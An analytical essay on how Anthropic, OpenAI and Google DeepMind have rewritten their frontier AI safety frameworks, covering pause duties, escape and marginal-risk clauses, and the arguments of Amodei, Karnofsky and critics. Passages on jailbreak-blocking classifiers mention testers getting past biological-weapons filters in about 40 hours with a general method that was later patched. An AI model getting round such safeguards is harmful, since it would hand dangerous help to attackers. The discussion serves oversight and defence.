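# When Safety-Focused AI Developers Relax Their Own Restraints to Stay at the Frontier

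## What safety-focused developers promised and what they have changed

In artificial intelligence, the frontier means the most capable systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy that lists the extreme dangers the company tests its models for and the steps it will take if it finds them. For example, a model might be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or it could do AI research well enough to help build its successors faster.

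Some rules in these frameworks are restraints, meaning they can delay or prevent a model's training, internal use or release. A restraint is a small burden while models are weak, but a large one once a model is strong enough to trigger it and a competitor without a similar rule is a few months behind or already ahead. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, published the first framework of this type, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It has rewritten the policy several times since. All three companies have at some point added wording about what happens if their rivals do not restrain themselves.

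### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which say that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it recalled that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces and that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The if-then format still let a company name a worrying capability in advance and promise to be ready for it.

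Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) placed a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess at ASL-1, which requires no safeguards. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable for those abilities to be useful in practice. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

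Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, sets a threshold called CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To judge this, Anthropic compares what those people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year. The ASL-3 safeguards apply unless Anthropic can show that the model falls short of the threshold. The deployment safeguards require Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to extract seriously dangerous help from the model consistently. The security safeguards require it to protect the model's weights (the numbers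 that make up the trained system) from criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from a state program that singles the company out.

Anthropic activated these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. One result of the effort was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

### The duty to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, if their capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while models were still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. If a model triggered a warning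 and the security measures for the next level were already in place, training could continue. Otherwise, Anthropic had to stop training until it either showed that the test had been too cautious or put the measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The same document made an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could envisage loosening the restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would help in the defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as it could.

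This exception did not cover ordinary competitors, which a footnote addressed separately. Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom."

Anthropic then made a series of mostly technical edits. In version 2.0, in October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin, saying that the science of testing could not yet support such a precise number. In its notes on that update, Anthropic (2026) listed four places where it had not met the letter of the old policy, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped the promise to define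 the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. Version 2.2, in May 2025, stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by employees with privileged access to the weights. The ASL-3 safeguards went live that same month. Anthropic said that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, so theft by a few insiders would barely change it.

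Anthropic kept a duty to stop through all of these changes, though with more flexibility. Under version 2.2, it could substitute interim measures that gave the same assurance as the full standard. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any comparably capable model until it had met the security standard.

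By then, Anthropic had changed how its policy treated competitors. A footnote introduced in version 2.0 and kept in version 2.2 applies if another frontier developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, and that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including that from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This is an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer drop a restraint if rivals do not observe a similar one. Its conditions are much broader than those of 2023. They do not require a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic would not have to consult a government first.

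### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole structure with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and had partly succeeded in starting a "race to the top", its theory that a careful company at the frontier leads rivals to copy its safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents.

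Anthropic changed its policy for several reasons. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act when a model crossed a threshold, but it believed that Washington had instead moved toward prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found the highest of its security levels, SL5, to be "currently not possible" and likely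 to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, has defended the change at greater length.

The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives most weight to rivals. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure the result that all would prefer. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

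The rewrite therefore removed Anthropic's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did, along with the general duty to pause. In their place, Anthropic listed measures in two columns. The first contains its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of competitors. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic believes these would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them, but it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

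Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but some other safeguards have gone from requirements to recommendations for the industry. Under version 2.2, a model able to dramatically accelerate AI research required at least ASL-4 security, which meant protecting its weights from theft by states. In version 3.4, security of roughly that strength is one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold consists of "moonshot" research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, alignment assessments (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and better in-house attempts to break its own safeguards.

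Three new instruments came with the two columns:

- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap** is a public list of goals against which Anthropic grades itself. It describes them as public goals and says they are not hard commitments, but it also undertakes to avoid weakening a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one result. In February the company set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, that would match all the outside participants in its reward program. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal complete on October 6, 2026.
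- **Risk Reports** appear every three to six months. In them Anthropic must assess the absolute level of risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.
- **External review** becomes compulsory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions so significant that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewers see an almost complete text and publish their verdict.

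The old escape clause has a successor in marginal risk analysis, under which Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already create. If the overall risk is high and this argument is part of the case for proceeding, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive's approval is not enough, and the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

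### What Appendix A still promises

In version 3.4, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay appear in an appendix on competitors, and each is tied to a scenario.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", the company has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic promises that it will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

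Anthropic's promise is different if it has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. In that case, it promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell, and to delay until it does.

In the last scenario, a competitor adopts a single safety measure that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay for this.

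In the policy, "highly capable" covers only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic makes no promise in the appendix to delay below that threshold, or when a rival with weak safeguards is level or close behind, which is the situation at the center of its argument for the rewrite. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in such cases and would "strongly consider" doing so. It added the statement that it is free to pause in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification.

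The later updates were smaller. Version 3.2, at the end of April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report. The fully unredacted text now goes to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it. Version 3.4 also redefined the research threshold, which became important that autumn.

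### Anthropic meets its own threshold

A model or a trend crosses the threshold for automated AI research if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration." For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, compared both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

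Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two years' progress in one, and because progress multiplies from year to year, the two years' gains are multiplied together. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years yield 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieves an 81-fold gain in one year has doubled its pace. This differs from doubling its researchers' productivity, since twice the research input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In version 2.2, Anthropic instead based the threshold on past progress, estimating the average gain between 2018 and 2024 at 35-fold a year. This put the threshold at 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

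Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to private data, examined that part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward "not yet". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

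Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the filings for its planned public share offering. In an amended filing of November 2, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing again on November 10 to say it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner quotes Anthropic's explanation that the determination rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the technical report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a trend, while the report concerned a single model. However, the public cannot check much of the forecast. METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing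 some material, including projections for future models.

Under version 3.4, crossing this threshold puts the company's plan for it into effect. The plan includes security projects, logs and alignment assessments, and Anthropic must report on their status, subject to external review. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything, but it could activate the promises to delay in Appendix A if one of the scenarios about competitors holds. It is unclear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable", because the determination concerned expected progress. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security at the corresponding point, but its thousandfold yardstick makes that a different threshold, so meeting one does not establish that Anthropic would have met the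 other.

### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well.

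OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, which it rewrote in 2026, included a clause on marginal risk. If another frontier developer released a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements in that area of capability. To do so, it had to rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's earlier footnote did not require safeguards stronger than a rival's and offered a campaign for regulation instead.

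Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework, which is built around "critical capability levels", in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them broadly. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and noted that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. The passage does not specify what would trigger a departure from the protocols or how the company would announce one. The company has since revised the framework.

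### Three kinds of change

The edits to these documents fall into three kinds, though a single edit can belong to more than one.

A company drops a restraint when that restraint no longer applies in any circumstances. In 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead.

A company makes a restraint conditional when the rule binds it only while rivals behave in a certain way. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk and Google DeepMind's passage on collective adoption are both examples. Anthropic's two main promises in Appendix A depend on what competitors can build or how safely they build it.

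A correction changes how a rule works but keeps its purpose. The longer testing interval is an example, at least if Anthropic is right that the three-month schedule produced rushed and worse tests. Most of the rewording of the research threshold is also a correction. For instance, the earlier text left unclear whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress held steady or slowed. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

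In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic moved from ambiguous thresholds to broader arguments about safety, which it presented as correcting a design fault. It also made the duty to pause conditional where Appendix A applies and dropped it everywhere else.

| Restraint | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: duty to pause | 2023: pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards lag behind capabilities | 2026: delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or to match competitors who all have strong safety | If one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace |
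| Anthropic: discounting risk because of rivals | 2023: other companies' dangerous models do not make ours acceptable | 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them. 2026: may argue from marginal risk, with board and trust approval if it plays a major role | Anthropic's added share of the risk would be small |
| Anthropic: security for models that dramatically speed up AI research | 2025: at least ASL-4, against theft by states | 2026: similar security recommended for the industry; own plan of research projects and monitoring | One company may be unable to achieve it alone |
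| Anthropic: testing interval | 2023: every three months | 2024: every six months | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| OpenAI: safeguards before release | 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | 2025: High-capability models need safeguards, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a comparable system without them | A rival's release raises the baseline risk and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
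| Google DeepMind: safeguards at critical capability levels | 2024: draw up a response plan when a model sets off early-warning tests | 2025: adoption of the protocols may depend on other developers | Some safeguards help society only if developers apply them broadly |

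## The case for loosening restraints

Anthropic's leaders and their supporters have defended the changes in company documents, essays and interviews, and each stresses a different part of the case. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any one careful developer does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.
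3. A restraint that rivals do not share costs the careful developer its place at the frontier.
4. Therefore, a careful developer should loosen a restraint that its rivals do not share.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a developer that loosens a restraint also adds some risk by training or releasing models it would otherwise have held back. The argument works only if this added risk is smaller than the risk that would come, on average, from keeping the restraint and possibly falling behind. To take invented numbers, suppose that a developer that keeps its restraint has a 50% chance of losing its place at the frontier, and that dropping the restraint adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If having this developer at the frontier lowers that chance by 2 points, keeping the restraint adds 1 point on average, so dropping it is better. If the developer's presence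 lowers it by only 0.6 points, keeping the restraint adds 0.3 points, so the developer should keep it.

The case for loosening restraints therefore depends mostly on the claim that a careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk. If that is false, a careful company that falls behind loses money and standing without leaving the world worse off. The claim is also the hardest to check, since doing so means comparing the actual world with one in which Anthropic dropped back or never existed. And a developer is careful partly because of its restraints, so each one it gives up slightly weakens the justification for its place at the frontier.

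Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for the opening premise in two essays in the autumn of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a "middle way". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei added that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

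If others will build AI anyway, Anthropic would not prevent a disaster by stopping. Stopping makes sense only if careful building no longer lowers the risk, so Amodei's own condition for giving up shows that his case depends mainly on the premise that careful building does lower it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, reaches the same conclusion in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic can justify the strategy only if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he doubts that they can.

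Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February rewrite to TIME by saying it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark Semafor quoted the next day. His condition was that rivals are moving fast, which is easier to meet than a condition that they are reckless. Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported Amodei's later estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

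### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei thinks Anthropic lowers the total risk mainly through a race to the top. He argues that when Anthropic shows a responsible practice is workable, market-like forces push other companies to adopt it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its detailed public accounts of risk should also improve outside oversight of the whole industry.

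Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because it is known for a particular practice. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralized.

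This is one executive's recollection, and he has a stake in the conclusion. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees how it could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices it is proud of, so a company they reject may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. The mechanism also seems to suit some practices better than others. A rival can add a filter against bioweapons questions, or publish a longer safety report, and win back a few engineers with modest effort. It is much less likely to pause training to win them back. If so, the race to the top is a better argument for leading with visible measures that are easy to adopt than for leading with restraints that require large sacrifices, and Anthropic divided its policy roughly this way in February 2026.

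Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. A company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He writes that Anthropic has tried to navigate this tension for six years, imperfectly and with many mistakes. Mowshowitz concludes more harshly that Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Whether that trade is a good one depends on how good the safety practices at the top are, and he considers Anthropic's woefully inadequate.

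In a footnote to his essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, just less powerfully. This softens his and Anthropic's earlier position. In October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had published a list of criticisms of Anthropic, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled this and two other items on the list better, but defended the rewrite of the RSP as necessary for flexibility. In the same reply, he still called the strategy "hugely more effective" at the frontier. If a company in second place keeps a good part of the influence, a restraint that delays it by a few months does less harm to the world than the premises suggest at first reading.

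The reply to Calvin also listed nine decisions that Amodei said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), one example is the company's safeguards against biological misuse, which are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei offered the list as proof of good faith. It also bears on the claim that restraints make a company lose its place at the frontier, because Anthropic accepted these costs and stayed there.

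### METR's escape clause

The idea that a company might set a restraint aside when its rivals ignore it is as old as the policies themselves. One week after Anthropic published its first RSP came METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general guide to writing such documents. METR, then called ARC Evals, raised the obvious objection: cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, and the policies would then have done nothing for safety, or made things worse. It suggested that developers write in some flexibility, which would work in this order:

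1. The developer comes to believe that the risk from other developers' continued scaling is unacceptably high.
2. It exhausts the other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
3. It may then, "in some scenarios", continue scaling its own models.
4. While it does so, it works with governments or other authorities to bring about immediate limits on scaling by all developers, itself included.
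5. It tells its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It must make clear that the catastrophic risks, including those from its own systems, are immediate and not hypothetical, and it is accountable for the decision to go ahead.

The developer would have to keep testing rigorously for dangerous capabilities. METR did not say that the developer must tell the public, but a company that told its whole staff and the government could hardly expect the information to stay private.

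METR's escape clause let a company out of its promise only if an executive signed a statement that the company's own work was unsafe. Such a statement would give regulators a reason to intervene and investors and staff a reason to leave, so nobody would use the clause lightly. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause was milder and did not include METR's sentence about scaling that is no longer safe.

### What Karnofsky says the policy was for

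Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3.0 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), published the day version 3.0 was released, is a long defense of it in his own name. He takes significant responsibility for the change, which he had pushed for over about a year. He presents the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws and says he is excited about it. He denies that it was a reluctant response to the failure of regulation, a failure he regards as old news.

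By his account, the policies had three goals. The first was to act as a forcing function, a public target that makes a company work urgently on safeguards because missing it would be embarrassing. The second was to test practices that lawmakers could later require. The third was to help people agree on the risks and what might reduce them. A substantial voluntary pause in AI development was "not a core goal". He thought a few developers far ahead of everyone else might conceivably slow down somewhat, but none of the three goals depended on that.

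Anthropic had introduced the policy with a different emphasis. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and said it was adopting the protocols unilaterally. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic then, so his memory of what he and METR intended could be accurate without describing what Anthropic told the public. He grants that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

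Karnofsky thinks the old policy had successes, and his best example is resistance to jailbreaks. He believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests largely because of pressure from the policy. But much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap enough to run. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions, and persuade outside platforms that offer Claude to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and other priorities, and some had their own opinions about what was dangerous. A published goal with an officer responsible for it got them to cooperate.

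He remains unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort. Readers who replied to his post also disagreed about how much protection the effort had provided. One thought a serious attacker could jailbreak any current model in roughly ten hours. Another, who had tested the defenses, answered that getting past the biological filters had taken more like 40 hours, that the method was general, and that the flaw was patched after the testers reported it. Even 40 hours is little compared with the work of building a weapon, but the hours probably understate the obstacle, because attackers who have to send many queries to find a weakness are easier to catch.

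Karnofsky calls the results on security mixed. The policy prompted a concerted effort to protect model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave Anthropic's network, and it led the company to build up its security staff and systems faster. But he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required them to stop even technically skilled colleagues with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

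### The grey zone

Much of Karnofsky's case rests on what he calls the "grey zone". A company enters it when it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models is low, and leaves it only when it can persuade most people that the risk is high. In 2023, he and METR had pictured something closer to a single threshold, which developers would reach early enough to avoid doing serious harm, but with evidence alarming enough to give a campaign for worldwide action a realistic chance.

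He changed his mind because Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive. More than nine months after the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects future dangers to follow the same pattern, with a long stretch of uncertainty before any proof.

This is why Karnofsky now thinks METR's language went too far. A company in the grey zone cannot honestly declare that its scaling poses an immediate catastrophic risk, because it does not know that, but it may also be unable to rule the risk out. The clause does not provide for this position, in which Karnofsky expects companies to spend most of their time. He adds that he and METR overestimated both what capability tests could reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. If he were writing the clause today, he would tone down "unacceptably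 high" and "immediate" but keep the underlying view that responsible developers should not slow down alone when others won't.

Some readers asked why Anthropic had not waited and invoked the escape clause when the time came, since the announcement might have shocked governments into acting. Karnofsky expects that it would have shocked nobody, and that other developers would have learned that a company can scrap its commitments without consequence as soon as they become inconvenient.

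His point about evidence is persuasive, but it supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. METR could have added a sentence for the grey zone, such as "we cannot show that our scaling is safe, and we are continuing because our rivals are". That statement would be true but still uncomfortable to sign. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, since they must assess the absolute level of risk and explain the decision to proceed.

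### Why ASL-4 might have meant years of pausing

Karnofsky says people generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection from state-backed attackers at the next thresholds for weapons and AI research. In February 2026, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. For instance, Anthropic might have had to offer its models only in very limited settings.

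He thinks such a slowdown might still have been worth it if the rest of the industry had slowed down too, which he finds implausible, or if the rest of the world had taken notice and changed its policies. But in the grey zone, a company that stops without convincing evidence looks as if it is "crying wolf", and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also suspects that the leading company is the most credible one to propose a general slowdown, so a company that first dropped out of contention might lose influence over it.

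Karnofsky drafted Anthropic's policy but disagrees with its description of a collective action problem, or at least with that term. The standard model of such a problem is the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Karnofsky strongly doubts that this model fits, and he does not regard the race as a coordination problem at all. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by the leader as an opportunity rather than a warning.

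The disagreement affects whether a promise by Anthropic of the form "we will if you will" can work. It could help slow the race if all developers want that, but if some simply want to win, only governments can move them. Karnofsky therefore expects little from the promises about competitors in Appendix A, describing them as a signal of intentions and rating both their benefits and their drawbacks as fairly low.

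### How rigid rules distorted the work

According to Karnofsky, the prospect of a forced pause affected Anthropic long before any model required one. Preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had helped the company reach ASL-3. The goals were so far off that staff could either try long shots, most of which would probably waste their time, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

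The effect on risk assessment troubled him more. Everyone knew that if Anthropic declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. But a rule that penalizes a company for an honest finding gives it a motive to avoid that finding, and outsiders most need the company to be honest about these tests.

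Later events fit this account but do not prove it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which by then no longer triggered a general duty to pause. It might have been slower to say so under the old rules. But the announcement came in a filing for a share offering, where a company has strong reasons to disclose too much rather than too little. Another way to address the distortion is to keep the consequence and let someone outside the company make the finding. Karnofsky favors external review but calls it "high-stakes" and "experimental", because few suitable reviewers exist and an unreasonable one could do damage that Anthropic would find hard to answer in public.

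### Risk reduction per unit of business pain

These complaints reflect a general view that a safety policy should aim for what Karnofsky calls "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He thinks some people want the strictest possible commitments because they place no value on a company's business goals, but says he favors his approach for the sake of safety. He argues that burdensome measures with modest benefits take up the time of the employees who care most about risk, tempt everyone else to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and create resentment of safety work in general.

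He therefore prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, just as he runs five kilometers faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to set a world record. Robustness to jailbreaks turned out to be such a target, but security against the most capable states did not. He admits that he had helped promote commitments of that kind, partly because he assumed companies would push back on anything they could not do.

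How convincing this argument is depends on how one thinks risk responds to effort. Karnofsky believes that each incremental improvement removes some risk, so it makes sense to start with those that require the least sacrifice. He explicitly rejects the view that humanity faces near-certain disaster unless safety becomes dramatically better than anyone now plans. Someone who holds that view would see little value in a long list of efficient small measures and would think that only measures requiring substantial sacrifice could matter.

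Karnofsky's standard is incomplete even on his own assumptions. A company can use a ratio of benefit to cost to decide which measures to take first, but not to decide how much remaining risk is too much. The old policy was meant to set that limit, at least in principle, by tying each level of capability to the safeguards that would make the risk acceptable. A company could adopt every efficient measure on Karnofsky's list and still be running an unacceptable risk. He acknowledges this and says that neither version of the policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

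He does not rule out pausing, either. He can imagine several plausible situations in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has written a private document about them. But he opposes promising a pause in advance, because the right moment depends on the political climate and on what evidence the company can show, and he has very little confidence that anyone could write those conditions down correctly. Amodei writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, it was unclear what developers would do with the extra time, because studying the models of that period to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, a pause date fixed in 2023 could easily have fallen in a year when pausing would have achieved nothing.

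### The argument from candor

Another argument, which applies whether or not a pause would be wise, is that a company that is going to break a strong promise does better to replace it now with a weaker one it will keep. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in admitting it. If companies put off the admission, he fears, they will one day call the whole policy ridiculous and throw it out, along with every other safety idea connected with it. Regulators may conclude from the rewritten policy that corporate promises are empty, or that they cannot leave safety to companies, and he thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

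Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reached a similar verdict after some hesitation. They write for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, and their reaction to the update was negative at first. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, and so fallen behind.
- It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
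- It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency in return.

Williams and Freund prefer the last, because they would rather a company admit its limits than hold on to promises it will not keep.

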